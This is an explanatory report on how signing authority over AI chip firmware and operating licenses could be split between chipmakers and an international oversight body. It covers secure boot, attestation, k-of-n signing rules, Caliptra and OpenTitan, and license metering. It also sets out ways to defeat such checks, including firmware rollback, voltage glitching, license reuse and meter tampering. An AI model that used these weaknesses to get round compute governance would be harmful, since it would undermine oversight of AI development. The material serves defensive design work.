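# Dividing signing authority over AI chips between chipmakers and an international oversight body

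## How AI chips check signatures today, and the proposal to split the signing

An AI chip is a processor built to do the enormous amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as NVIDIA's well-studied H100. Like almost any modern chip, the H100 depends on firmware, the low-level code that it loads at start-up and that controls everything it does afterwards, from managing memory to launching a customer's program. Firmware can be updated after the chip is sold, so whoever can install it decides what the chip will do. Chipmakers guard that power with cryptographic signatures, and the H100 runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

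Since 2024 several researchers have proposed using the same signature checks for public oversight of AI. A chip would also need a signed permission from a regulator, which in the more ambitious proposals is an international body. That raises the question of how to divide the signing between the company that designs the chip and the body that oversees its use.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a fixed-length number called a hash or digest. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest. A digest can therefore stand in for the firmware it came from.

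A signature links a digest to the holder of a secret. The signer generates a private key, which stays secret, and a related public key, which anyone may have. In RSA, the scheme that the H100 uses at start-up, the public key is a large number *n* (the product of two secret primes) together with a small exponent *e*, and the private key is another exponent, *d*. To sign, the signer pads the digest into a standard format to get a number *m*, then computes *s* = *m*^*d* mod *n*. To check the signature, anyone can compute *s*^*e* mod *n* and see whether the result is *m*. Finding *d* from the public key would require factoring *n*, which is infeasible when *n* is 3,072 bits long. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*, part of the documentation for an open-source security chip, divides the check into four steps: get the public key, compute the digest of the firmware image, run the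 signature calculation to recover the encoded message, and check that message.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular private key approved these exact bytes, but not that the code is safe. The chip must also use the right public key, because an attacker could sign malicious firmware with his own private key and supply the matching public key. The chip therefore relies on two things that nobody can alter after manufacture. The boot ROM is the first code the chip runs, and it is fixed in the silicon. Fuses are on-chip bits that the factory can write once and nobody can reset.

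NVIDIA's documentation for its BlueField network processors describes how the two work together. The public key arrives from outside the chip. The boot ROM hashes it and compares the result with a hash in the fuses, and only then uses the key to check the first piece of firmware. Storing the hash saves space, since a 384-bit digest takes an eighth of the fuses that a 3,072-bit key would. A public key that the chip's hardware pins down in this way is a root key. The start-up check as a whole goes by the name of secure boot, and its rule is short. Let *f* be the hash in the fuses, *pk* the public key that comes with the firmware, and *v* the firmware's version number. The chip runs the firmware only if

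- the hash of *pk* equals *f*,
- the signature on the firmware is valid under *pk*, and
- *v* is at least the version floor, the lowest version the chip will accept, which it stores so that the number can only rise.

### From power-on to the first computation

The first processor to run inside an H100 is the small Foundation Security Processor (FSP). According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, it starts from its own boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the host computer. Some boards also carry a separate security chip, the CEC, which starts even earlier. In a forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, NVIDIA explained that the CEC authenticates the FSP's firmware and that the FSP's boot ROM then authenticates that firmware again.

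In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) instrumented NVIDIA's open-source driver, the program on the host computer that operates the GPU, to reconstruct how the GPU loads its firmware. The driver places two firmware images in ordinary memory: a small loader, and the main firmware for the GPU's control processor. It then sends the FSP a message giving the loader's location, its hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP copies the loader in, checks the signature and lets the loader run. The loader then checks the main firmware and starts it. A sequence like this, in which each stage checks the next before handing over control, is called a chain of trust.

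The GPU can now compute, but a company renting it in someone else's data centre may first want proof of what is running on it. The H100's confidential-computing mode provides this through attestation, in which the chip signs a report on its firmware and settings. NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU combines this secret with hashes of its firmware at start-up to derive a key for signing reports. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component or setting. The customer's software compares these hashes with reference values from an NVIDIA server. It also follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate and queries another NVIDIA service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. If everything matches, the customer can mark the GPU as ready and send it work.

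### One signer

Every check in that sequence depends on NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), secure boot verifies that NVIDIA has signed the firmware and lets nothing else execute. NVIDIA also issues the root certificate for attestation, supplies the reference values and runs the revocation service. An outsider who checks whether an H100 is in a good state is therefore checking whether it is in a state NVIDIA has approved.

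Two further protections go with the signature check. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, quotes NVIDIA's product brief for one H100 model, according to which the CEC provides "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". Rollback protection enforces the version floor, because old firmware keeps its valid signature and an attacker could otherwise reinstall a release with a known flaw. For example, according to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a Hopper system (the H100's generation) that uses the company's Secure AI features with firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. Key revocation lets the chipmaker retire a signing key, for instance after a theft, so that chips stop accepting it.

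Different chips on the board provide these protections. During a shortage of CEC chips, NVIDIA began offering some cards from the earlier Ampere generation without them. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products without CEC*, a notice to customers, those cards kept secure boot and rollback protection, which the GPU provides, but lost key revocation and firmware attestation. A design that relies on revoking a key may therefore work on some boards and not others.

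Newer chips still have a single signer. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, follows the same FSP-led sequence in the kernel documentation. Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver code that a Blackwell GPU can also start its control processor through another security engine, SEC2, but the kernel documentation rules SEC2 out of the process. Public sources do not resolve the disagreement, though neither account includes a signer other than NVIDIA. Attestation on Blackwell still chains to the manufacturer's root of trust, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 system, which NVIDIA announced at the CES trade show in 2026, extends encryption across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. This larger protected zone does not determine who may sign the code inside it.

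### Where the second signer came from

The idea reached a policy audience through *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. It proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required an operating license, that license was current. The license key would come periodically from "the manufacturer (or a regulator)". Which of the two issued the key mattered little for American export controls, the report's main concern, but it matters a great deal for international agreements, which the report treated as a later application.

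In April 2024, Petrie's paper described a minimal working version that needs no new hardware. The chipmaker ships a firmware update, after which the chip halts unless it has a license, a small signed file that lets one chip run for a set number of clock cycles. The chipmaker still signs the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key, and the regulator signs the licenses. Petrie left open who the regulator would be and suggested that several regulators might sign each license, so that a thief would need more than one key. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept might take three months and a more robust version six.

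*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a three-part study for the British research funding agency ARIA, took the idea to the international level. Its design, called flexHEG, adds a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip or small group of chips. This separate, auditable security processor sits between the chip and the outside world, checks rules and can block the chip. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could hold the power to set the rules. In the most ambitious version, either a few key states or a large majority of all participating states sign the updates, and a guarantee processor that goes too long without an update (the suggested limit is three months) shuts its chip down.

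### Three arrangements

The proposals differ in what the second signer signs. An authority, meaning an international body that acts as a single signer however its members vote, could sign licenses and usage policies. A license gives a particular chip limited permission to operate, and a usage policy sets rules on what governed chips may be used for. The authority could also countersign firmware, adding a second signature to code the chipmaker has already signed.

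| Arrangement | Firmware | Licenses and usage policies | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chipmaker signs | Chipmaker signs, if there are any | Current practice for firmware; the "manufacturer" option in CNAS for licenses |
| B | Chipmaker signs | Authority signs | Petrie's design, with an international body as the regulator |
| C | Chipmaker and authority both sign | Authority signs | An inference from published parts; no full specification exists |

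Under A, the chipmaker can do everything alone. Under B, the authority can withhold permission from a chip but has no say over the code that checks for permission. Under C, new firmware cannot run until the authority approves it. FlexHEG falls between B and C, because states sign updates to the guarantee processor, while the AI chip beside it would presumably still run its maker's firmware.

### Why divide the power

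The case for leaving everything with the chipmaker is mostly practical. The chipmaker wrote the code, can test and repair it, and already has servers that deliver updates to customers. Petrie wanted to use those servers to distribute licenses, but argued that chipmakers should probably not decide who gets one. He saw a conflict of interest, because a company that refuses a license must live with the bad publicity. The commercial problem seems larger, since the applicants are the chipmaker's customers and each refusal makes its product less useful to them. Petrie also thought that outside reviewers should audit the design, since a chipmaker would want to build it cheaply and disturb its customers as little as possible.

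A second objection to A is strongest between states. The chipmaker is subject to some government, so if it alone can switch chips off, other countries have to trust that government as well as the company. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 governance mechanisms, calls the main objection to remote disablement political, since a single holder of that power gains leverage that many states will find unacceptable. An international signer spreads that leverage but does not remove the distrust. Petrie and colleagues concede that it is extremely difficult to find a body that all the major powers would give such authority, which is why they want to rely on the hardware as much as possible.

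An authority would have the mandate but lack the means to write firmware. Even specialists find the existing code hard to inspect. Gu and colleagues had a working H100, NVIDIA's patents and an open-source driver, but still could not tell whether the FSP or SEC2 sets up the confidential mode and produces the attestation report, because a company talk attributes these jobs to the FSP and the patents attribute them to SEC2. They judged that this made no difference to security because both engines lie inside the trusted boundary, but a body about to countersign the code could not leave the question open.

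This is the main difficulty in choosing between B and C. Under B, the authority's licenses work only as long as the chipmaker's firmware enforces them. Petrie's list of threats includes theft of the chipmaker's signing key and an employee inserting a back door, and in either case the altered firmware would pass every check. In principle, C closes that gap, because a thief or disloyal employee would also need the authority's key. But a countersignature adds little protection if the people giving it cannot read the code, and every repair has to wait for two organisations. Petrie and colleagues propose a partial solution, in which the manufacturer would share design documents and source code and go through each design decision with experts from the other side.

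### What exists in late 2026

No public account of NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips lists a public authority among the signers. Public documentation of AI chips' security features is limited, as Petrie complained in 2024, so there could be an undisclosed public signer. However, a second signer would serve little purpose if nobody could confirm it existed.

The closest working system to the proposed split signing is Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into larger chips. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by the consortium behind the design, lists GPUs among the target devices and AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as the founding companies. The consortium's specification provides for two equal signatures on firmware, one from the device's manufacturer and one from its owner, so that a cloud company can block updates it has not authorised.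 This covers much of the engineering that the proposal requires, but it gives the second key to the chips' owner, which is the party the oversight body would be trying to govern.

Ansari rates hardware-enforced licensing as still needing research and development, and multiparty cryptographic control of training runs, where several governments must approve a run before it starts, as speculative. No prototype of such control existed in April 2026, and nobody had settled how to manage the keys, who the signatories should be, or what happens when one of them fails to respond. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could close the hardware gaps in 18 months to four years. Ansari, citing the same report, adds four years for the new chips to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years from the start of serious work.

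In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sketched an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate. He paired it with a Secure Chips Agreement that would bar states without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. On-chip features come third in his phases for that agreement, after a chip registry and random audits, and he expected the institutions to take years or decades to build. In April 2026, Ansari described international proposals of this kind as still conceptual or in early negotiation. Petrie and colleagues also put the founding of an international body late in their sequence, after governments have begun to require secure chips in some of their data centres at home and abroad.

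## How a chip checks two signatures

A chip can use the second key only at the points where its start-up sequence calls for it, whichever institution holds that key. Nobody has published a complete sequence for a chip that needs approval from both a chipmaker and an international authority. Combining Petrie's license check with the boot code of existing security chips gives a plausible sequence, but it remains an inference until somebody builds it.

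### From the root keys to the compute units

The sequence has five steps:

1. The boot ROM finds the root keys by checking the keys supplied with the firmware against the hashes in the fuses.
2. The boot ROM verifies the chipmaker's signature on the firmware and, if the authority countersigns, the authority's signature too.
3. The boot ROM compares the firmware's version number with the version floor. If the number is high enough, it starts the firmware.
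4. The firmware verifies the license. The authority's signature must be valid, and the license must fit this chip and have some allowance left. A usage policy would go through the same signature check.
5. The firmware enables the compute units, the parts of the chip that do the arithmetic for AI models.

The boot ROM must finish the first three steps before any firmware runs, and each step relies on data that an earlier one has authenticated. For example, the version number is part of the signed data, so the boot ROM can't safely use it until the signature check has passed.

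The whole sequence reduces to a short logical condition. Let *M* stand for "the chipmaker's public key matches the fuses and its signature on the firmware is valid", and *A* for the same statement about the authority. Let *V* stand for "the version is at or above the floor", and *L* for "the license has a valid signature from the authority and fits this chip". Under arrangement B, in which the authority signs only licenses and usage policies, the compute units run only if

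*M* ∧ *V* ∧ *L*

where ∧ means "and". Under arrangement C, in which the authority also countersigns firmware, they run only if

*M* ∧ *A* ∧ *V* ∧ *L*

In pseudocode, with the difference between the two arrangements fixed in the ROM at manufacture:

```
COUNTERSIGN = ...            # False under B, True under C

def start(fw, license):
    # boot ROM
    if hash(fw.maker_key) != fuses.maker_hash:            halt()
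    if not valid(fw.maker_key, fw.body, fw.maker_sig):    halt()
    if COUNTERSIGN:
        if hash(fw.auth_key) != fuses.auth_hash:          halt()
        if not valid(fw.auth_key, fw.body, fw.auth_sig):  halt()
    if fw.body.version < version_floor:                   halt()
    run(fw)

    # firmware
    while not (valid(license_key, license.body, license.sig)
               and fits(license.body, chip, fw)):
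        license = wait_for_license()
    enable_compute()
```

*L* is less reliable than the other terms in these conditions because the firmware evaluates it, while the boot ROM evaluates *M*, *A* and *V*. If the chipmaker signs a release that skips the license check, the condition for B shrinks to *M* ∧ *V*, so the chipmaker can act without the authority. The condition for C shrinks to *M* ∧ *A* ∧ *V*, so the authority would have had to countersign the release.

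In Petrie's design, the firmware contains `license_key`, the authority's public key for licenses, so the chipmaker can replace the key in its next release. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that keep the license provider's key in memory nobody can modify. This stops the chipmaker from replacing the key, but the code that uses the key would still be the chipmaker's firmware.

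Licenses and firmware signatures also take effect at different times. In Petrie's design, a chip without a license still starts, but it reports that it has none and refuses all computation until it receives one. When the allowance runs out, the chip halts and checks for another license, so step 4 recurs as long as the chip is in use. Firmware checks happen less often. In Caliptra, the open root-of-trust design, the boot ROM validates firmware after a cold start or a live update, but CHIPS Alliance specifies no validation after a warm reset, in which the chip restarts without losing power. An authority that refuses to countersign a release therefore keeps that release off the chip, but the chip can keep restarting with the last version both parties signed, and the authority can stop it only by withholding a license.

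An attacker with the chip on a workbench can also attack the signature checks. *Part II* of the flexHEG study (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common method, which is to replace the firmware and then disturb the chip's supply voltage at the moment of the signature check, so that the check wrongly passes. Designers respond by repeating important steps and comparing the results. When Caliptra's ROM checks ML-DSA signatures, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, it also represents success and failure as two 32-bit numbers that differ in every bit, so flipping one bit cannot turn a failure into a success. Under Arrangement C, the attacker has to defeat a second signature check, but can probably use the same equipment.

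### Counting signatures and naming signers

The guarantee processor in flexHEG, the separate security processor that can block an AI chip, needs its own rule for accepting updates. Petrie and Aarne propose a "k of n" rule, under which any *k* of *n* authorised signers can approve an update. Their purpose is to stop any single party from imposing excessive restrictions. In condensed form, their algorithm is:

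```
def approve(update, signatures, signers, k):
    digest = sha256(update)
    approved = set()
    for name, sig in signatures:
        if name in signers and name not in approved:
            if valid(signers[name], digest, sig):
                approved.add(name)
    return len(approved) >= k
```

The table `signers` lists the authorised parties and their public keys. The algorithm ignores signatures from anybody else and keeps the approvals in a set, so one party cannot reach *k* by submitting the same signature several times. However, the set holds names rather than keys, so a party that registered one key under two names would count twice.

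The algorithm treats all signers as interchangeable. This is a problem when they have different jobs, as they would if the chipmaker, the authority and a third party, such as a testing laboratory, could all sign.

| Rule | Smallest groups that can approve an update | Can the others act without the authority? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | Chipmaker; authority | Yes |
| 2 of 2 | Chipmaker + authority | No |
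| 2 of 3 | Chipmaker + authority; chipmaker + laboratory; authority + laboratory | Yes |
| 3 of 3 | All three | No, but the laboratory also has a veto |
| Chipmaker and authority by name | Chipmaker + authority | No |

Under 1 of 2, either the chipmaker or the authority can act alone. Under 2 of 3, the chipmaker needs a second signer, but that signer need not be the authority. Under any *k* of *n* rule, a signer has a veto only if the other *n* − 1 signers are too few to reach *k*, which requires *k* = *n*. A rule that only counts signatures therefore gives a veto to every signer or to none.

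Arrangement C with exactly two signers is a 2 of 2 rule, so counting signatures works. However, losing either key blocks every later update, which makes a third key tempting. A spare key under a 2 of 3 rule solves that problem but removes the authority's veto. If the chipmaker keeps the spare, it can approve updates alone.

The remedy is to name the roles. The last line of the algorithm becomes:

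```
    return "chipmaker" in approved and "authority" in approved
```

Within a role, a signature can still depend on how many parties sign. For example, any ten of fifteen member states could produce the authority's signature, and either of two company offices could produce the chipmaker's, because the parties within each group do the same job. A spare key for one role then cannot produce the other role's signature.

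Petrie and Aarne leave room for such rules, suggesting that an update to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a change to one setting within a fixed range might need fewer signatures. They also allow an update to change who may approve later updates, which is where a counting rule is most dangerous. Under a 2 of 3 rule, the other two signers could approve one update that permanently removes the authority from the table. Naming the authority in the rule protects it only if changing the rule also requires its signature.

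### Binding the license to the firmware

Even when every signature is genuine, an owner can combine signed firmware and licenses in ways that neither signer intended. Petrie's license identifies the chip but not the firmware it should run. Suppose the chipmaker's release 8 limits how many chips can work together on one job, and the authority issues a license assuming the chip runs release 8. Release 7 has no such limit, but it has a valid signature and is still above the version floor. The owner can install release 7, present the license, and run the chip without the limit.

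Petrie and Aarne close this gap by having each license state a minimum version number. The guarantee processor blocks the AI chip if its version is lower. The license then rules out release 7 but accepts anything newer. Under arrangement B, the chipmaker could sign a release 9 that weakens the limit, and the existing license would work with it.

A stricter license would contain the hash of the firmware it applies to, so neither the chipmaker nor the owner could change the firmware without needing a new license. This would give the authority something close to a countersignature, while the chipmaker would still sign the firmware. Updates would take more administrative work. If 100,000 chips have licenses for release 8, even a small fix in release 9 would require 100,000 new licenses before all the chips could install it and keep working. The authority could reduce the disruption by listing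 two hashes in each license during a changeover, or by signing one list of approved releases that every license refers to.

Hash binding fails if the firmware computes its own hash, because an unapproved release could report the hash of an approved one. A component that runs before the firmware, or outside it, has to compute the hash and pass it on in a form the firmware cannot alter.

OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, already binds signatures to hardware in this way. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the signer of the first updatable stage can choose certain facts about the device, such as all or part of its identity number or its current state. The boot ROM reads those facts from the hardware, hashes them together with the code, and checks the signature against the result. If somebody copies the code to a chip where those facts differ, the hash changes and the signature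 check fails.

The same method could bind a license to firmware. The authority would sign a digest of the license and the approved firmware's hash, and the chip would rebuild the digest using the hash its boot ROM had measured. Neither Petrie's license nor the flexHEG version includes this step, but it would use only operations the chip already performs.

### Who runs the check

Petrie proposes putting the license check in the chipmaker's own firmware, which is the quickest place to add it. Under arrangement B, it is also the weakest place, because the chipmaker can change the code meant to restrict its own customers.

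A check in the boot ROM cannot be changed after the chip is made. Under arrangement C, the ROM has to check the countersignature on the first firmware it loads, because if a first stage signed only by the chipmaker did this instead, the chipmaker could replace that stage with one that did not require the authority's countersignature. But a mistake in a boot ROM is permanent too, so designers put as little there as possible. OpenTitan's ROM does minimal setup, authenticates the next stage and jumps to it. A boot ROM also finishes its work within moments of power-on. It could check a license at each start, but an owner who never switched the chip off would never need a new license. Metering has to continue while the chip is working, so it belongs in firmware or dedicated hardware.

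A third place for the check is a guarantee processor, which can keep running beside the AI chip and stop the chip when a license expires. Because it is smaller and simpler than an AI chip, its designers could publish the whole design without revealing the chipmaker's trade secrets, and inspectors could compare the design with scans of randomly chosen processors. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result, which is appropriate because all three do the same job. They warn, however, that one compromised processor might make it easier to sabotage the chip.

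The guarantee processor's position determines how much it can enforce. Petrie and Aarne's preferred design, the "interlock", puts it on the path that data takes into and out of the AI chip, for example by modifying the network card. A rogue release on the AI chip could then skip its own license check but still couldn't move data past the guarantee processor. That would fix the main weakness of arrangement B without requiring the authority to read and countersign the chipmaker's code. However, it adds a second device whose firmware needs signatures, which again raises the question of who signs.

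Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to build the hardware into the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Replacing an existing component would be faster, but an attacker could more easily separate the replacement from the chip it guards.

### Caliptra: two signatures on the same firmware

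Caliptra shows how the firmware half of arrangement C works in practice, with the device's owner as the second signer. Its specification calls the chipmaker the "vendor". CHIPS Alliance dates version 1.0 of the specification to March 2024 and version 2.0 to July 2025. Version 2.1 is still a draft, with unfinished parts marked in the text.

According to the draft from CHIPS Alliance, the boot ROM works through twelve steps, which fall into five groups:

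1. It hashes the vendor's list of keys and compares the result with the fuses, then checks that the vendor keys in use are on the list. It does a similar comparison for the owner's keys.
2. It rejects any vendor key that the fuses mark as revoked.
3. It computes one digest for the vendor and one for the owner, and verifies the vendor's signatures and then the owner's.
4. It uses hashes in the signed data to check the two firmware images.
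5. It compares the firmware's version with the floor in the fuses, unless a fuse setting has switched this comparison off.

Both parties sign a short header at the front of the firmware package. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, which in turn contains the hash of each image, so the ROM verifies signatures only on the header, however large the images are. Because the package has only one header, a vendor signature from one release and an owner signature from another cannot both be valid. The vendor's digest ends after a field of vendor data, while the owner's also covers the field of owner data that follows, so the owner can set the dates on the certificates that Caliptra issues without a new signature from the vendor.

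If the authority took the owner's place, the chipmaker could not install new firmware without the authority's approval. But three details of the current design would have to change.

- Caliptra enforces the owner's identity only if the owner's key hash is in the fuses. If that field is zero, the ROM takes whatever owner key arrives with the firmware and uses it until the chip loses power. Anybody with a vendor-signed release could then add an "owner" signature of his own.
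- The vendor's hash goes into the fuses during manufacture, whereas the owner's can go in later. An authority would need its hash in place before the chip left the factory, or somebody else could fill the field first.
- The surrounding chip reads the owner's hash from the fuses and reports it to Caliptra. Caliptra requires that particular owner's signature only if it receives the report, so a chipmaker whose own boot code left the report out would disable the authority's veto.

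What the two signatures cover also depends on how the chipmaker integrates Caliptra. In "passive" mode, Caliptra checks its own firmware and records hashes of everything else, but the surrounding chip authenticates its own code. An authority's signature on Caliptra's firmware would then have no effect on the code that runs the AI processor. In "subsystem" mode, introduced in version 2.0, Caliptra also authorises the firmware for the rest of the chip. CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest* describes the list it uses, which both the vendor and the owner sign. For a countersignature to control the code that runs the AI processor, the chip would need subsystem mode or an equivalent.

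### OpenTitan: two signers for different code

In OpenTitan, two parties sign separate parts of the chip's code. The "silicon creator" puts the first public keys into the chip at manufacture and stays the same for the life of the chip. The "silicon owner" is whoever currently controls the chip. The boot ROM checks the creator's signature on a stage called the ROM extension, which the creator can update after sale. The ROM extension then checks the owner's signature on the next stage, and the owner signs all code from that stage on.

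The result resembles arrangement B more than C. The owner can block any later code it has not signed, but the ROM does not require the owner's signature on the ROM extension. The creator could therefore sign a new extension that ignores the owner's keys, just as a chipmaker under B could sign firmware that ignores the license.

A more interesting design for oversight would reverse the roles, though nobody appears to have proposed it. If the authority were the creator, it would sign a small first stage that checked licenses, and the chipmaker would sign the much larger firmware above it. The authority would need to understand only its own stage. It could also refuse the chipmaker's code altogether, and it would be responsible for low-level code that every chip depended on.

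| Signer | Can block | Cannot block |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra vendor | Any new firmware | Restarts with firmware that both parties have signed |
| Caliptra owner, with its key hash in the fuses | Any new firmware, including security fixes | Restarts with firmware that both parties have signed |
| OpenTitan creator | New versions of the ROM extension | The owner's later code, unless the creator changes the extension |
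| OpenTitan owner | Later code that it has not signed | A new ROM extension with the creator's signature |

OpenTitan also allows the second signer, the owner, to change. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, either the creator or the previous owner must endorse the new owner's key, depending on the transfer model. If an authority were the owner, the chipmaker could replace it without its consent under the model that requires the creator's endorsement, but not under the one that requires the previous owner's.

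### Signature schemes, sizes and costs

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and ECDSA, the schemes most firmware signatures now use. Nobody has built one, but a new scheme cannot be added to the boot ROM after manufacture, and a chip may stay in use for years. Petrie and Aarne therefore want quantum-resistant signatures on updates, and add that advances in AI could speed up quantum computing. The US government's CNSA 2.0 guidance called for one such scheme, LMS, by 2025.

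Caliptra supports LMS and a newer scheme, ML-DSA-87. OpenTitan's current secure-boot page also specifies ML-DSA-87, but another OpenTitan page specifies SLH-DSA for the same chip. The sizes in the last three rows come from CHIPS Alliance, and those for RSA follow from its 3,072-bit key.

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Designed to resist quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-3072 | 384 | 384 | No |
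| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 96 | No |
| LMS, with Caliptra's settings | 48 | 1,620 | Yes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | Yes |

Both projects pair an older signature scheme with a newer one. OpenTitan's ROM requires a valid ECDSA signature on the ROM extension, and also a valid ML-DSA-87 signature unless a fuse setting disables that check. When both are required, an attacker has to break both schemes, which protects the chip if the newer one turns out to have a flaw.

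When each of the two signers uses both ECDSA and ML-DSA-87, the boot ROM verifies four signatures. The keys and signatures for both signers total 14,822 bytes, compared with 384 bytes for ECDSA alone. The larger total is still small compared with the firmware, and the fuses still hold only one hash per signer.

Checking signatures also takes little computation. To verify an LMS signature under Caliptra's settings, the chip completes 51 short chains of hashes and then follows a path through a 15-level tree, which takes roughly 400 short hash calculations. ML-DSA needs a different kind of arithmetic, which OpenTitan speeds up with a cryptographic coprocessor called OTBN. A second signer doubles the computation, but the chip checks signatures only when it loads firmware.

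The choice of signature scheme matters more for licenses than for firmware, because the authority signs a firmware release once for all chips but signs a separate license for each one. An LMS key is a tree of single-use keys, and using one of them twice can let an attacker forge signatures. The signer must therefore keep a reliable record of which keys it has used, which is harder for an authority with signing machines in several countries. A tree with 15 levels supplies 32,768 signatures. Caliptra gives the vendor 32 trees and the owner one. The owner's tree would last an authority indefinitely for firmware, but it would run out before the authority had licensed 100,000 chips once.

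ML-DSA has no such limit. Signatures for those 100,000 licenses would total about 463 megabytes. An authority could therefore use LMS for its few firmware approvals and ML-DSA for licenses, as long as the chip could verify both. Caliptra's fuses select only one of the two for firmware, so the license check would need its own support for ML-DSA.

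## The license that the authority signs

Under arrangements B and C, the authority would sign licenses every day but firmware or usage policies only occasionally. Petrie's 2024 paper describes such a license in enough detail to examine each field.

### What the license contains

| Part of the license | What the chip checks | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Chip ID | It matches the chip's own ID | One license unlocking thousands of chips |
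| License ID | It is higher than the ID of any license the chip has used | An owner using the same license again and again |
| Allowed clock cycles | The number is reasonable, for example not negative | A malformed license upsetting the meter |
| Signature | It is valid under the authority's public key | An owner writing his own licenses |

A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. Petrie chose cycles because they are the closest measure of how long a chip has been in use and because every AI chip can already count them. He only wanted to switch chips on or off, so he didn't need a finer measure.

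His example license allows 10^15 cycles, but he gives no clock speed. At an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second, the license lasts 10^15 ÷ (1.5 × 10^9) ≈ 667,000 seconds, or 7.7 days. At 2 billion, it lasts 5.8 days.

Cycles measure time rather than work, so the same license allows more computation on a faster chip design. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a license could instead set its limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up AI training. If a chip performs 10^15 FLOP a second, Petrie's example license covers about 6.7 × 10^20 FLOP, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 150,000 licenses. The licenses would not show whether they were used for one training run or for 150,000 unrelated jobs.

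### Checking, recording and counting down

After secure boot, the chip searches its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, for a license that passes all four checks. It records the license ID as used, adds the number of cycles the license allows to a meter and starts work. The meter counts down as the chip runs. Petrie suggests letting the chip store several licenses so it doesn't have to stop when the meter reaches zero.

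The chip has to record the license before it credits the allowance, and it should confirm that the record was written. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, warns that writing an antifuse depends on a high-voltage source outside the memory, which an attacker might disable. If the chip didn't check, the attacker could block the write and load the same license after every restart.

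An attacker can also tamper with the meter, run work in a way that avoids the chip's checks of it, or disable the halt. Petrie (2024) suggests reading several clocks and comparing them. This deters tampering only if a mismatch carries a penalty, such as losing the remaining allowance, and an honest owner with a faulty clock would face the same penalty. He also suggests tying the check of the meter to operations that the chip must perform often and that are hard to switch off.

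### Preventing reuse

A license ID prevents reuse only if the chip's record of used licenses is secure. If the record is stored in ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy the memory before using a license and write the old contents back afterwards. Signing the record doesn't help, because the old record has a genuine signature too.

Petrie prefers to keep the record in fuses, which nobody can reset. He guesses that current chips have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If 100 are free and each license uses one, the chip can accept 100 licenses in its lifetime. To cover five years, each license would have to last at least 18 days, more than twice as long as the license in his example.

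Under this numbering, an owner who loads license 7 before license 6 can never use license 6. If the authority mistakenly signed a license with an enormous ID, the chip would reject every ordinary license after it. Petrie's checks would not catch this mistake, though they would catch an absurd allowance. Requiring each ID to be exactly one higher than the last would prevent both problems, and the authority could sign a replacement for any lost license.

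If a chip has no secure memory to spare, Petrie proposes using a random number, or nonce, instead. The chip generates a nonce at start-up, the owner sends it to the authority, and the authority signs a license containing it. The chip accepts only a license containing its current nonce, so old licenses stop working after a restart. However, the owner has to contact the authority every time the chip loses power.

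### Lost allowances and stockpiles

In Petrie's 2024 design, switching the chip off destroys any unused allowance, because the chip has already recorded the license as used and saving the balance would require rewritable memory that outsiders cannot alter. If a chip loses power at a random moment during a 30-day license, the owner loses 15 days on average. Each restart also uses up a fuse, so a chip that loses power once a week would use 100 fuses in less than two years.

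Owners will therefore want spare licenses, but spares weaken the authority's control. An owner with ten unused licenses like the one in Petrie's example could keep a chip running for 77 days after the authority stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that the authority require attestation that a chip has used its earlier licenses before issuing more. The authority would still have to decide how many spares to tolerate.

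An owner can also save up operating time without hoarding licenses. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an operator could secretly leave a chip idle so that its allowance lasts longer than the authority expects. They suggest usage reports as a check. An expiry date on the license would be more direct, but the chip would need a clock that the owner could not stop or set back, even while the power was off.

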